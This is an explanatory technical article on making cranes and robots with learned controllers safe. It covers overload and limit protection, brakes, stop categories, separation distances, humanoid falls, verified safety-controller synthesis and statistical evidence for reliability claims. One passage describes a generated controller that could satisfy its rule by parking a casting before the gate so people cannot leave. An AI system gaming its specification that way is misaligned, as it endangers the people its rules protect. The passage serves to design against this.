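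A torque limiter, a clutch that slips when the pull is too strong, handles that case better because it doesn't have to measure anything. If it sits between the motor and the rope drum, the motor's momentum can also make it slip. A clutch set to slip at 350 kg would not slip during normal lifts and would keep the pull below 375 kg. Worn plates may slip too early, though, and the load can then sink if the only brake is on the motor side. ONR lists the torque limiter together with protection against lowering too far.

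### Stopping at the top

Lytle reports that double blocking accounts for about 20% of crane accidents. The rope can break and the load fall in less than a second, so no operator can react in time.

Cranes with enhanced safety features have two upper limit switches that work by different means. One may count the turns of the rope drum, and the other may trip when the hook block hits it. The first switch stops the hoist but still allows lowering. The second cuts all power, because the hook can reach it only if the first has failed.

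The switches need to be far enough apart that a normal stop at the first doesn't trip the second. If the hoist rises at 0.2 m/s, takes 0.1 seconds to react and then 0.2 seconds to stop, it travels another 4 cm, so the switches need at least 4 cm between them. The second needs at least as much clearance below the crane.

Lytle says operators should never use the limit switch as their normal way of stopping, and the same should apply to learned software. A controller that raises every casting until the first switch stops it leaves only one switch in reserve.

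People should inspect the machinery after a collision even if it seems undamaged. On one 40-ton crane, the upper limit switch failed and the hook block hit the crane. The crane then worked without trouble for about three years before anyone found a twisted shaft and cracks inside the gearbox.

### Brakes that can shake the casting loose

Springs normally clamp a hoist brake shut unless an electromagnet holds it open, so the brake closes if the power fails. For critical lifts, Hoist Magazine calls for two holding brakes, each able to stop and hold the full rated load. Technicians need to test them one at a time, because one good brake can hide the failure of the other.

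Brakes on the motor cannot stop the drum if the gearbox between them breaks, as one did at Comanche Peak. ONR therefore suggests considering an emergency brake on the drum. A broken shaft does not cut the power, so this brake needs a trigger other than power loss. An overspeed detector on the motor may miss the failure, since the drum can race while the motor turns normally. A comparator can detect it by checking the drum's speed against the motor's.

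Suppose that the comparator and the drum brake take 0.2 seconds to act. The casting has by then fallen about 20 cm and is moving at 2 m/s. If the brake stops it within 0.1 seconds, the gripper has to hold

200 × (9.81 + 20) ≈ 6,000 N

Even on a clean casting, the gripper can hold only 4,200 N, so the brake would stop the gripper, but the casting would fall. Stopping over 0.2 seconds instead would require only about 4,000 N, which the gripper can just hold, but the casting would drop another 20 cm before it stopped.

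The same brake can do harm even when nothing has broken. A false signal from the comparator could stop a normal descent hard enough to pull the casting from the jaws, and every sudden stop shortens the life of the gears. ONR also warns that when somebody releases an emergency brake to recover a load, there may be no other protection left.

### Locking grippers and second ropes

ONR expects powered attachments to keep hold of the load if the power fails. In some grippers, springs close the jaws and air pressure is needed only to open them. In others, the motor drives the jaws through a worm gear, which stops the jaws from turning the motor. With tongs, the weight of the casting squeezes the jaws together.

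The learned controller can still open the jaws at 2 m if the gripper has only a spring or a worm gear. To prevent this, the gripper needs a latch that the casting's weight holds shut, so that the jaws can open only when something else supports the casting. The latch enforces the earlier rule for opening the gripper, and it needs no sensor or program to do so. Like any lock, it cannot correct a bad grip. It can also jam when the casting is safely on the floor, and ONR accepts that positive latches may be impracticable on remotely operated equipment for this reason.

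Another option is to duplicate the parts that hold the load. The NRC treats a lifting device as having two independent load paths only if each can hold the load in a stable position by itself. The example machine would fail that test below the hook even with two ropes, because both end at the same gripper. A second pair of jaws would have to grip the casting elsewhere and be able to keep it level without the first pair. It may be simpler to swing a steel tray under the casting after the trial lift, so that the casting would fall only a few centimetres if it slipped.

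According to Lytle, broken drive parts cause only 6% of crane accidents, while rope damage causes 33%. Lytle concludes that drum brakes and duplicated load paths are an expensive protection against the 6%. That seems to undervalue second ropes a little, since they should help when one rope breaks, unless the same fault has damaged both.

### Why a 125% proof test may not be enough

Before a crane enters service, its owner normally tests it with about 125% of its rated load, or 375 kg for the example machine. This shows that the crane can hold a steady weight, but the forces in a fault may be much higher.

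Suppose two ropes share a 240 kg load, each holding 120 kg, and one breaks. The other must now hold all 240 kg, but it has to stretch further to do so. As it stretches, the load drops, gathers speed and overshoots its new resting point. For an ideal elastic rope, the peak load on the rope is 360 kg, three times what it held before. ONR gives an increase of 200 to 300% or more, which here means a peak of at least 360 to 480 kg. In the proof test, the same rope held only half of 375 kg, or about 188 kg. The surviving rope therefore has to withstand about two to two and a half times its test load, or more.

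Slack ropes are even more dangerous. If a casting slides off a ledge and falls a distance h before the ropes tighten, the peak force is

F = W × (1 + √(1 + 2kh/W))

where W is the weight of the casting and gripper and k is the stiffness of the ropes. With the stiffness assumed above, 1 cm of slack produces a peak equivalent to 790 kg, and 10 cm produces about 1,800 kg. The jaws would probably lose the casting first, since even the 1 cm fall takes more than the 4,200 N that they can hold.

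Using the crane below its rating helps less than it seems to, because the force in a snag comes from the motor, not from the weight of the load, so a more powerful motor can make the crane less safe. Repeating the proof test every year doesn't fully solve the problem either, because frequent tests can shorten the crane's life.

The owner could instead limit the force with a torque limiter and test it. Engineers would snag a dummy load, record the highest pull the limiter allows, and show that every rope, hook and beam can withstand more than that. The forces from a rope breaking, or from a load falling until a slack rope catches it, would still need their own calculations because the limiter does not control them.

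### Keeping people clear

A fence has no sensor to fail. It must be far enough away that nobody can reach the load over or through it, and strong enough to stop a casting that swings or rolls into it. The gate is its weak point, and people can defeat the fence altogether, as they did at the plant where Andrew Tibbott died.

If people have to share the area with the machine, a laser scanner can measure how close they are. The machine slows down as someone approaches and stops before they can meet, which engineers call speed and separation monitoring. ISO/TS 15066, a specification for robots that work near people, gives a formula for the minimum distance. With constant speeds it becomes

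S = K(Tᵣ + Tₛ) + vTᵣ + B + C + Z

Here K is the person's walking speed, usually taken as 1.6 m/s, and v is the machine's speed. Tᵣ is the time the machine takes to react, Tₛ is the time it then takes to stop, and B is its braking distance. C allows for a body part that reaches ahead of what the scanner detects, and Z covers measurement errors. The formula was written for robot arms, so a crane needs an extra term for the load's swing. After an abrupt stop from speed v on a rope of length L, the load swings out by v√(L/g).

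For the example machine, assume a speed of 1 m/s, a reaction time of 0.2 seconds, a stop that takes 0.5 seconds and 2 m of rope:

| Part of the distance | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Person walks towards the load | 1.6 × (0.2 + 0.5) | 1.12 m |
| Crane travels before braking | 1 × 0.2 | 0.20 m |
| Crane brakes | 1 × 0.5 ÷ 2 | 0.25 m |
| Arm reaches ahead of the legs that the scanner detects | Allowance | 1.10 m |
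| Measurement errors | Allowance | 0.10 m |
| Load swings | 1 × √(2 ÷ 9.81) | 0.45 m |
| **Total** | | **3.22 m** |

The scanner must therefore stop the crane while the person is at least 3.2 m from the edge of the load. The 1 m margin in the earlier path check is enough for a pillar, but not for somebody walking towards the load. If the crane moves at 0.25 m/s with the same braking force, the required distance falls to about 1.9 m. The reduction is less than three-quarters because a person's reach stays the same.

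Unlike a robot arm, a load on ropes can keep swinging after the machine has stopped. The extra 0.45 m keeps the person out of the load's reach only until the crane has stopped. Someone who keeps walking can still walk into the load, which is a good reason to prefer a locked gate.

The formula also doesn't account for falling loads. A casting that slips from 2 m while the crane travels at 1 m/s lands about 0.64 m further along the crane's path and may then topple. For a load whose centre of gravity is higher than its base is wide, NRC adds a margin equal to the load's height. The area people must keep out of has to allow for both the forward travel and the toppling.

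Some robots may touch people as long as the contact is gentle. ISO/TS 15066 suggests a limit of 140 N for a lasting push against the chest, and twice that for a brief knock. If the hanging load pins somebody against a wall and the crane travels another 12 cm, the sideways push is

240 × 9.81 × 0.12 ÷ 2 ≈ 140 N

At 1 m/s, the crane would need 45 cm to react and stop, and the sideways push would reach about 530 N. At 0.25 m/s, the push would stay below 80 N. Low speed can therefore make a sideways push tolerable, but a casting lying on somebody presses down with about 2,000 N however slowly the crane was moving.

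### What independence requires

A barrier is more than the device that stops the machine. ONR's *Safety systems* (2024) counts everything that the safety function needs: the equipment that detects the fault, decides what to do and acts, along with supporting services such as power and calibration. If the learned controller can disable any of these, the barrier isn't independent. An overload trip could share each part with the controller or keep it separate:

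| Part | Shared | Independent |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | The controller's computer passes on the load reading | The trip has its own load sensor |
| Logic | The limit is a line in the controller's software | A separate safety relay compares the reading with the limit |
| Power | A fault in the controller's supply can disable the trip | The trip has its own supply, and the hoist stops if that fails |
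| Final action | The trip asks the controller to stop the motor | The trip cuts the motor's power, and springs close the brake |
| Settings | Anyone on the network can change the limit | Only a technician with a key can change it, at the cabinet |

ONR says that most industrial cranes combine control, protection and motor circuits in one system, with little or no separation, and that these systems are there to protect the crane from damage. An owner who adds learned software to such a crane can't assume that the crane's existing trips are independent barriers.

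In its draft principles, ONR expects nobody to be able to change a safety system's settings or logic except through secured maintenance equipment under strict control. A remote update that retrains the grip software and also resets the load limit would break that rule, even if the reset was accidental. The trip can send its status to the controller, but the controller should not be able to send anything to the trip. Software that corrects unsafe commands may prevent many accidents, but it doesn't count as independent if it relies on the controller's cameras or computer.

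One way to test independence is to imagine that the learned controller always gives the worst possible command, such as raising the hoist without stopping, driving at the end of the rails at full speed or opening the jaws at 2 m. The upper limit switches, the buffers and the weight-held latch should still work. If the controller grips a casting by its rim, none of these devices will prevent a drop, so the owner needs the tray, the low carrying height or the fence.

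Even an independent barrier can wear out if the controller triggers it 50 times a day. ONR expects safety actions not to reset themselves. If a person has to reset the trip each time, somebody will at least notice that the controller keeps making the same mistake.

### How reliable a barrier has to be

The hazard analysis provides the numbers for this. Take double blocking on the example machine. Suppose that the learned controller, the height sensor and the motor drive each have a fault that would run the hoist into the crane once in six years. Together they do so once in two years. Each time, the ropes break and the casting falls. With the original layout's 5% chance that someone is in the area and 10% chance that the casting hits them, the rate without limit switches is

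0.5 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.0025 people hit per year

or one in 400 years. If the owner's target is one in 100,000 years, the switches must reduce the risk by a factor of 250. They may fail no more than once in 250 times when called on, which is in the range for SIL 2. For nuclear plants, ONR expects at least two redundant means of protection at this level, which fits the pair of switches that Lytle describes.

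The owner has to add the three faults together before doing this calculation. If the owner assessed them separately, which ONR calls "salami slicing", each would require a factor of only 83, and SIL 1 would appear to be enough.

The weakest number is the learned controller's one fault in six years. After a bad update, it might run the hoist too high every day. The owner can avoid relying on that number by assuming that the controller is always trying to lift too far, so that a casting falls as soon as the switches fail. One fall in 200 hits somebody, so the switches may fail dangerously no more than once in 500 years:

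1 ÷ (500 × 8,760) ≈ 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ failures per hour

This is again SIL 2, and also PL d. The decision tree in ISO 13849-1 gives the same PL d when people are seldom in the area, an injury could be fatal, and there is little chance of escape.

The result still depends on how often people are in the area. ONR advises a generous allowance for such figures, because they can change without anyone revising the analysis. If the owner later put a workbench there and someone was present during half the lifts, the switches would have to be ten times as reliable, which means SIL 3 or PL e.

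## Stopping safely with a load in the air

When a limit switch or an overload trip stops the hoist, the load is still in the air. ONR warns that with some lifts, the hazard remains until the load is on the ground.

### Why cutting the power may not help

The effect of a power cut depends on what holds the load. A spring-closed brake and self-locking jaws keep holding it, but an ordinary electromagnet releases it almost at once. A vacuum gripper loses its grip gradually as air leaks back under its cups. If the cups start with twice the pull they need and lose 2% of that starting pull every second, the load falls after 25 seconds. ONR advises normally using vacuum and magnetic lifting only where a drop would be tolerable, and considering a second means of support where there is no alternative.

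A load on ropes keeps swinging after the crane has stopped. A two-legged robot, however, needs power to stay upright.

An emergency stop cannot correct every fault. According to ONR, it helps against uncontrolled lowering only when the fault is in the speed control, not when a mechanical part such as the gearbox has broken.

### The three stop categories

IEC 60204-1, a standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three ways to stop:

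| Category | What happens | On the hoist |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The motors lose power immediately | The brake closes abruptly |
| 1 | The motors slow the machine to a stop, then lose power | The hoist slows down, then the brake closes |
| 2 | The motors slow the machine to a stop and keep their power | The hoist slows down, and the motor can hold the casting |

An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1. The difference matters if the example machine is lowering an oily casting at 1 m/s. A category 0 stop within 0.1 seconds requires about 4,000 N of grip, but friction can hold only 2,800 N, so the casting falls. A category 1 stop over half a second requires

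200 × (9.81 + 2) ≈ 2,400 N

and the casting stays in the jaws. It travels 25 cm before stopping instead of 5 cm, though, and the stop depends on a working motor drive. A separate timer should therefore cut the power if the hoist is still moving after, say, 0.7 seconds.

A category 2 stop suits short interruptions, but a faulty drive could start moving the casting again, so a separate monitor has to cut the power if that happens. Whatever the category, the stop must not open the gripper.

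### Four events on the example machine

The best response depends on what has gone wrong and where the casting is:

| Event | Normal response | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| Power loss | Hold the casting with the spring brake and locked jaws | Lower it by a manual release if the power stays off |
| Person enters | Stop travelling and hold | Finish setting down if the casting is almost on its stand |
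| Suspected slip | Slow to a stop, then lower | Move aside first if someone is below |
| Learned controller lost | Let a fixed program finish the movement or set the casting down nearby | Hold if the path is not clear |

The gate's lock should need power to open, so that nobody can walk in under the casting during a blackout. The gate also needs an inside handle that works without power, so that anyone already inside can get out. When the power returns, the crane must stay stopped until a person restarts it, because someone may have entered while the scanners were off.

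If a person enters the area while the crane is holding a casting, stopping is usually the safest response. Lowering the casting could crush the person, and driving it away is usually too slow. Accelerating at 0.5 m/s², the crane needs two seconds to move 1 m, while a person walks that far in about 0.6 seconds. A stationary load is also easier to avoid. But if the casting is 5 cm above its stand and the person is 4 m away, lowering it is better, because the crane can set it down in half a second at 0.1 m/s, whereas stopping would leave it hanging for as long as the person stayed.

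If a casting seems to be slipping from the crane's grip at 2 m, holding it there risks a fall from that height. Lowering it at up to 0.5 m/s, with a gentle start and stop, takes about five seconds, and each metre of descent reduces the energy of a possible fall by about 2,000 J. If the alarm was false, the crane loses only a little time. Squeezing harder may help, but it can also push the load out, as it did with a cable in the trials by Jian and colleagues.

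A crash of the learned controller is easy to detect if the controller has to send a signal every 0.1 seconds. Once the casting has passed its trial lift, the machine no longer needs the software that chose the grip. It still needs a route, so the fixed program should store paths to several set-down places. *Safe-ROS* (2025) suggests something similar for a nuclear inspection robot, in which an independent, verified module uses stored waypoints to guide the robot back.

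Retreating makes most sense when something blocks the way ahead, such as a parked forklift. The crane can return to the last set-down place if a fresh scan shows that the floor behind it is still clear.

### Getting a stranded casting down

Some stops leave a casting that the machine cannot lower by itself. ONR expects owners to have an effective way of recovering a broken-down crane, to test it during commissioning and to maintain it afterwards. For the example machine, the plan might be:

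1. A supervisor keeps the gate locked and disconnects the learned controller, so that a restart cannot move the crane.
2. A competent person, trained to judge lifting equipment, inspects the ropes, gripper and casting from outside the area where the casting could fall or swing.
3. The crew uses a forklift to push a strong stand under the casting, without anyone going beneath it.
4. The crew lowers the casting onto the stand.
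5. The competent person examines the crane before anyone uses it again.

The fourth step can be the most dangerous. Suppose the hoist gearbox has broken and the emergency brake on the drum has caught the casting at 1.5 m. Only that brake is holding the casting, and somebody has to release it to lower the casting. If the brake sticks open for half a second, the casting falls 1.2 m and reaches 4.9 m/s. ONR's warning about releasing emergency brakes applies to this situation.

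A stand a few centimetres below the casting provides a second layer of protection. A second hoist could also take the weight before anyone releases the brake, although ONR points out that another lifting system may add risks. If the broken crane blocks access from above, the owner must have planned another method in advance.

Recovery can also require someone to override a trip, for instance to free a casting caught under a beam. ONR calls for the override to reset automatically or stay under management control. Otherwise the next lift could begin with overload protection switched off.

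### Robots that fall when they stop

A humanoid is closest to a safe stopped state when it is sitting or kneeling with its load set down. Cutting its power while it stands can make it fall. Humanoids now weigh nearly 200 pounds (91 kg), according to a Wall Street Journal article that Mint carried in July 2026. In the article, Michele Silva of the safety engineering firm Reynolds & Moore warned that a humanoid without power "can fall over and crush you". Makers said they knew of no serious injuries or deaths caused by humanoids, but few of these robots work close to people yet. At one car-parts factory, for example, Agility's robots work inside a Plexiglas cage.

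An 80 kg robot whose centre of mass drops by 0.9 m releases about 700 J, as much as the example machine's casting and gripper falling from 0.3 m. If the robot is 1.8 m tall and topples rigidly from a 5° tilt, it takes about 1.3 seconds to hit the floor. It can hit anyone within about 1.8 m, or further if its arms are stretched out.

#### Controlled collapse

Neura Robotics makes a two-legged robot that weighs 80 kg. The company's founder, David Reger, says that after a fault such as an unresponsive knee, the robot tries to regain its balance and, if it can't, collapses onto itself. The article that reports his claim gives no test results for it.

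Researchers have measured falls, mainly to reduce damage to the robot:

- In *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a completely uncontrolled fall was the worst on all three measures of damage. A policy trained to fall well had the lowest contact force and motion energy. A policy without that special training did worse than simply holding a default pose on two of the measures.
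- *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations* (2025) reports that a G1 humanoid had the highest accelerations and joint forces when its motors went limp, with impact peaks above 400 N.
- *SafeFall* (2025) covers more than 5,000 simulated falls. Its trained policy reduced the peak contact force by 68.3% compared with letting the walking software carry on.
- *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety* (2026) describes real falls of a PM01 humanoid. Without padding, it suffered severe damage after one or two dynamic falls. With padding, it survived more than 30 in a row, and the median impact pressure fell from 19.5 to 11.3 MPa.

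The padding results are the most useful for a safety case about power loss, because padding works without the motors, sensors and power that a trained falling policy needs. But a fall that is gentle on the robot may still injure a bystander. Even 11.3 MPa is nearly five times the limit that ISO/TS 15066 suggests for brief contact with the breastbone, although pressure against a person would differ from pressure against a floor. The policy in *SafeFall* also learned to twist the robot's waist by 180 degrees, which may protect a joint but could swing an arm or a heavy box into somebody.

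#### What happens to the load

If the 80 kg robot holds a 15 kg box 0.4 m in front of its centre of mass, the combined centre of mass moves forward by

15 × 0.4 ÷ 95 ≈ 0.06 m

If the robot's toes are 12 cm in front of its centre of mass before it lifts the box, holding the box uses up half its margin against falling forwards. Letting go restores the margin, but the box, dropped from 1.2 m, hits the floor or someone's foot with about 180 J of energy. The sudden change in weight can also upset the robot's balance. If the robot keeps hold of the box, it can't use its hands to break a fall.

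Setting the box down properly will usually take longer than 1.3 seconds, so the robot has to start at the first sign of trouble, such as a weak battery or an overheating knee, while it can still balance. Sudden failures leave no time for this, so the safety case also needs a barrier that does not depend on the robot's balance, such as a fence set far enough back to allow for the robot's height, its reach and the distance the box could travel.

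Some makers use wheels instead of legs. Dexmate puts the battery and electronics of its robots in a wheeled base, which lowers the centre of mass and makes tipping less likely, but not impossible. Its co-founder Yuzhe Qin says that the robot "will not fall", but this is also a manufacturer's claim.

*Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most of the research concerned physical safety and that standards lagged behind the technology. An international standard that deals with loss of stability is not due until mid-2028.

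### Generating and checking the stopping rules

Rules for stopping and resuming can conflict, especially when several things go wrong together. In *Safety Controller Synthesis for Collaborative Robots*, Gleirscher and Calinescu (2020) developed a way to generate the rules and check them by computer. They modelled a British factory cell where an operator works with a robot arm and a spot welder.

Each hazard in the model has three main phases: inactive, active and mitigated. For example, when a range finder detects the operator near the active welder, the hazard becomes active. The safety controller might then switch off the welder, stop the robot and tell the operator to leave. This mitigates the hazard, but work can resume only after the operator has left and the system has been reset. The model also includes sensor failures, which leave the hazard undetected.

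A tool called YAP turns these descriptions into a Markov decision process, a model that lists the possible states, the choices in each state and the probability of each result. Another program, PRISM, checks the model for properties such as whether the cell can finish its work after a hazard. It then selects the responses that score best on goals like high productivity or low nuisance. The largest model, with seven hazards and accidents, had about 22,000 states, and each selection took less than a minute.

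The average chance of avoiding an accident from a dangerous state depended heavily on the goal PRISM selected for. It was at least 98% when the goal was the best use of the safety controller, but fell to 71% in one model when the goal was productivity. These figures are useful for comparing controllers but not for predicting accidents, because Gleirscher and Calinescu had to guess the probabilities, including a 5% chance that the range finder would miss someone.

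In *Verified Synthesis of Optimal Safety Controllers for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021), Gleirscher, Calinescu and colleagues turned the selected controllers into working code and tested them in a digital twin, a detailed simulation of the cell. In 100 runs with one operator, the controller handled every hazard correctly. When the team added a second operator, whom the model did not include, the controller failed to detect that person beside the active welder. The most productive safety controller outproduced one that always stopped by about 40%, but at a higher modelled risk, so the more flexible rules were mainly a way to recover lost production.

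*Safety Controller Synthesis for a Mobile Manufacturing Cobot* (Stefanakos, Calinescu and Douthwaite, 2022) extended this work to a robot that moves between machines, again using a digital twin. *Complete Test of Synthesised Safety Supervisors for Robots and Autonomous Systems* (2021) added tests that can show the generated code is correct, under certain assumptions about how it was built.

#### A rule that never finishes

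Stopping the robot arm often mitigates a hazard, but a slipping casting remains dangerous until it is on the ground. In the notation of a model checker, the crane needs to satisfy

AG (slip → AF grounded)

AG means "at every point in every possible run", and AF means "sooner or later, whatever happens". The formula fails if the crane must not lower a casting onto a person and somebody stays underneath, because the crane would wait until the casting fell. Letting the crane move slowly to a clear patch of floor solves this problem if such a patch exists and the travel motor works. AF also sets no deadline, and a slipping casting may not hold for long, so the owner should add a time limit.

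A generated controller can exploit the assumption that people underneath always leave eventually. If its only duty is to lower the casting once people have left, it can satisfy that rule by parking the casting in front of the gate so that nobody can leave.

In *Realizability Is Not Enough*, Conner, Luzier and colleagues (2026) found a related problem: some generated robot supervisors met their formal specification but could enter loops from which they could never reach their goal. On the crane, for example, a supervisor might grip a casting, detect that it is slipping, put it down and try again forever. The researchers' software now checks each supervisor for such loops and for dead ends, and will not build one that fails.

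Each end state also needs checking. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) describes a model of a nuclear inspection vehicle that aborts its mission when its battery runs low. A vehicle on the floor can usually stop where it is, but a robot carrying a load has to abort while it still has enough power to put the load down.

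## What can be claimed for a learned controller

Barriers and stopping rules limit the harm from a bad grip, but the owner will also want to know how often the learned controller chooses one. For conventional software, engineers would present a complete list of requirements, a review of the code, and tests that run every path through it, but none of these works well for a trained network.

### Why the usual evidence does not fit

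Safety arguments for software have traditionally depended on proving that a program always behaves predictably and safely, according to *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), from the Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), a professional body. Developers build AI with methods very different from those that conventional safety standards recommend, so the IET expects AI to need different safety arguments.

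Developers usually train a network because they cannot write down the rule they want. An engineer can specify that a gripper's jaws must close at least 3 cm from any edge, but not which pixel values show an edge under rust. The training images replace that part of the specification, so any case missing from the images is also missing from the requirements.

A code review of a learned controller examines a fairly short program that multiplies and adds numbers. The program may contain no errors and still produce terrible grips, because its behaviour depends on the millions of numbers set in training.

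Path coverage is too easy to achieve. A typical network makes the same calculations in the same order for every picture, so one test picture of a casting can run every line of its code and give 100% coverage.

Mathematical proof can answer narrow questions, such as whether a slight change in brightness could alter the network's output for one picture. However, Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) note in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* that these proofs do not yet scale to the size of many industrial networks. The ordinary software around the network still needs the usual evidence.

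### AMLAS: from a requirement to a working machine

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes how to build a different argument. AMLAS covers the learned component, while SACE, the other York method, covers the whole machine. AMLAS has six stages, and each produces part of an argument in GSN. The full process yields 34 pieces of evidence, according to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a published safety case for a learned pedestrian detector.

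**Scope.** Engineers begin with the machine and decide what it needs from the learned component. Suppose the owner of the example machine wants no more than 1 lift in 100,000 to continue with a bad grip, meaning one that would not hold the casting through an abrupt stop. If the trial lift catches 99 of every 100 bad grips, the controller may choose a bad grip in no more than 1 lift in 1,000:

1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1/100,000

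This requirement does not mention neural networks and could apply equally to a human rigger.

**Requirements for the network.** Developers then translate this into something they can measure. Paterson and colleagues use the example of a car that has to recognise stop signs. It must detect a sign in 95% of video frames within 80 m and place it within 1.2 m of its true position. The car sees each sign in many frames, so it can afford to miss a few. The crane chooses only one grip per lift and needs a stricter requirement, such as:

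*In at least 99.9% of lifts, the chosen grip point is at least 3 cm from every edge of the casting, for all twelve types, at every level of rust the foundry delivers, and in light from 100 to 2,000 lux.*

Somebody must also show that a grip that meets this requirement is secure. A grip 10 cm from the edge of an oily casting can still slip, so the requirement needs a limit on oil or another check, such as the trial lift at half force.

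**Data.** The pictures need four properties:

| Property | Meaning | On the example machine |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The data resemble what the machine will encounter | The pictures come from the crane's own camera and foundry |
| Accuracy | The labels are right | Staff label a grip "good" only after a pull test at 4,000 N |
| Balance | Every class has enough examples | A rare type of casting gets as many pictures as a common one |
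| Completeness | The data cover all the expected conditions | 12 types, 3 levels of rust and 3 levels of light make 108 combinations, all with pictures |

In the road example, the pictures came from Germany, so the developers had to remove signs that British roads do not have. There were also too few pictures of heavy rain, so they added synthetic ones. Synthetic pictures of rust could fill a similar gap for the crane, but only if the network responds to them as it does to pictures of real rust.

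The team divides the data into three sets. Developers train candidate networks on the first and compare them on the second. A separate team keeps the third for verification, and the developers never see it.

Developers usually train many candidate networks and record why they chose one. Suppose two candidates meet the requirement. One refuses 5% of castings and chooses a bad grip once in 3,000 lifts, while the other refuses none and chooses a bad grip once in 1,100. The first chooses fewer bad grips, but its refusals bring a worker to the crane 2,500 times a year.

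**Verification.** The separate team looks for failures, so its pictures should include more hard cases than normal use would. The team can also make conditions worse until the network fails. If the network fails below 90 lux, a limit of 100 lux leaves little margin.

**Deployment.** A network that passed its tests on a large computer may perform worse on the crane's smaller one, which might store the network's weights less precisely. The team therefore repeats the tests on the crane. It also records its assumptions, such as the camera's position, and arranges to monitor them.

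AMLAS needs changes for reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns by trial and error. Such a controller has no fixed set of labelled pictures, so *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) replaces the data sets with plans for training, internal testing and verification. If the controller trains in a simulator, the simulator needs the same four properties as the data. The paper also recommends judging sequences of actions instead of single ones. This makes sense for a crane, where each small acceleration may be harmless but a badly timed series can build up a large swing.

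Paterson and colleagues acknowledge that AMLAS leaves some questions open, including how to choose precise measures of safety and how to justify the data. The owner can use the method to see where the 99.9% figure belongs in the argument, but somebody still has to show that the network achieves it.

### Two exercises by British regulators

In 2023 ONR and the Environment Agency examined whether a nuclear site could claim any such figure. They brought together regulators, site operators and AI specialists to discuss mock safety cases, including one for an AI-controlled robotic glovebox. Their *Pilot of a regulatory sandbox on artificial intelligence in the nuclear sector* records the results, which are not formal regulatory positions.

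The group did not think a numerical reliability claim could currently be made for the AI component. It also felt that such a number could encourage the wrong behaviour, and noted that earlier attempts to assign AI a safety integrity level (SIL) had failed. Where an AI failure could have significant consequences, the report advises owners to assume a failure probability of 1.

The safety case then depends on everything around the AI. For the glovebox, the main change would be a containment that can withstand any force the arm might exert in a fault. Alternatives included a weaker arm and a design in which the arm cannot hit the containment. A separate system without AI could confirm each movement. The group also recommended locking the model so it cannot learn in use, and controlling any later changes.

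A failure probability of 1 is a severe assumption for the example machine. Suppose the controller chose a bad grip every time and the crane dropped all 50,000 castings. The better route and locked gate, which previously gave 70,000 years between people hit, would now give only

1 ÷ (50,000 × 0.0005 × 0.01) = 4 years

A trial lift that catches 99% of bad grips would raise this to 400 years. But somebody would stop the crane long before it dropped 50,000 castings, and the owner could set it to lock after the first drop. The steel tray under the casting is closer to the strong glovebox, because it can limit the fall no matter how often the grip fails.

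ONR's next exercise, reported in *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026), examined proposals for networks that interpret images, either to find defects in X-ray pictures of welds or to characterise nuclear waste. It did not cover robot control. ONR found no fundamental reason why the proposals would be incompatible with existing regulation. It considers networks with a single task easier to validate, partly because a person can check the answer against the same picture.

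The weld project's numerical target is to detect 90% of the defects that require action, with 95% confidence. Detecting about 30 such defects without a miss would show this. The waste project includes a network that detects only about 80% of its target items, and a separate gamma detector checks the items the network identifies. A crane that may drop 1 casting in 100,000 has an allowed failure rate 10,000 times lower than the weld network's, and nobody can re-examine a grip after the casting has fallen. The 2026 results therefore do not overturn the 2023 advice about robots.

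### How many lifts a claim needs

In principle, testing could provide the missing number. By the earlier rule, if n lifts are made without a drop, the 95% upper limit on the drop rate is about 3/n. The rule works because, if the chance of a drop is p per lift, the chance of n lifts without one is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e⁻ᵖⁿ when p is small. This falls to 5% when pn is about 3.

Showing fewer than 1 drop in 100,000 therefore takes about 300,000 lifts, or six years on the example machine. Shorter tests show much less:

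| Lifts without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Time on the example machine |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | Under 2 hours |
| 20 | 14% | Under 4 hours |
| 300 | 1% | 2 days |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 3 weeks |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 6 years |

(The top two rows use the exact formula, because 3/n is too high for such short tests.)

A single drop during the six years would raise the requirement to about 474,000 lifts, or nine and a half years. Even a good controller could easily drop a load in that time. To have a 90% chance of completing 300,000 lifts without a drop, its true drop rate would have to be about 1 in 2.8 million lifts, nearly 30 times better than the target.

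The trial lift could cut the testing from years to weeks. The owner could support the 1-in-1,000 requirement with 3,000 good grips in a row, and the 99% detection rate with 300 deliberately bad grips that the trial lift catches every time. However, the confidence that both figures hold may be as low as 90%, and the 300 bad grips need to resemble the controller's own mistakes. Multiplying the two rates is also far too optimistic if the controller and the trial lift both tend to fail on oily castings.

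#### When the formula misleads

The formula assumes that lifts are independent, that the castings in the test resemble those in later use, that the machine stays the same, and that somebody notices every failure.

Independence between lifts is doubtful for a learned controller. Suppose the foundry delivers castings in batches of 1,000, and the controller handles each batch either entirely well or entirely badly. The 300,000 lifts are then only 300 independent trials. Even if all of them succeed, 1 batch in 100 could be bad, and the robot could drop all 1,000 castings in a bad batch.

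Data from a fleet can shorten the time needed to collect enough lifts. Sixty identical cranes would make 300,000 lifts in about five weeks, but the lifts can be counted together only if the cranes use the same software and gripper on similar castings. A software update that introduced an error in assessing rust could also affect all 60 cranes on the same day. ONR and the Environment Agency thought that operating records from robots might help support more modest reliability claims.

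A simulator might run 300,000 lifts overnight, but the results would apply only to the friction, rust and light it simulated. A perfect score might only mean that the simulation left out a hazard such as oil. Simulation is more useful for finding failures, because engineers can then try to reproduce them on the real crane.

Deliberately hard tests produce a higher failure rate than normal use, but they can disprove a claim with relatively few lifts. Suppose 1% of the castings in normal use are oily, and the robot drops 6 out of 300 oily castings in a test. Oily castings alone would then cause about 20 drops per 100,000 lifts in normal use, so a claim of 1 drop per 100,000 lifts is almost certainly false.

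### What experiments have found

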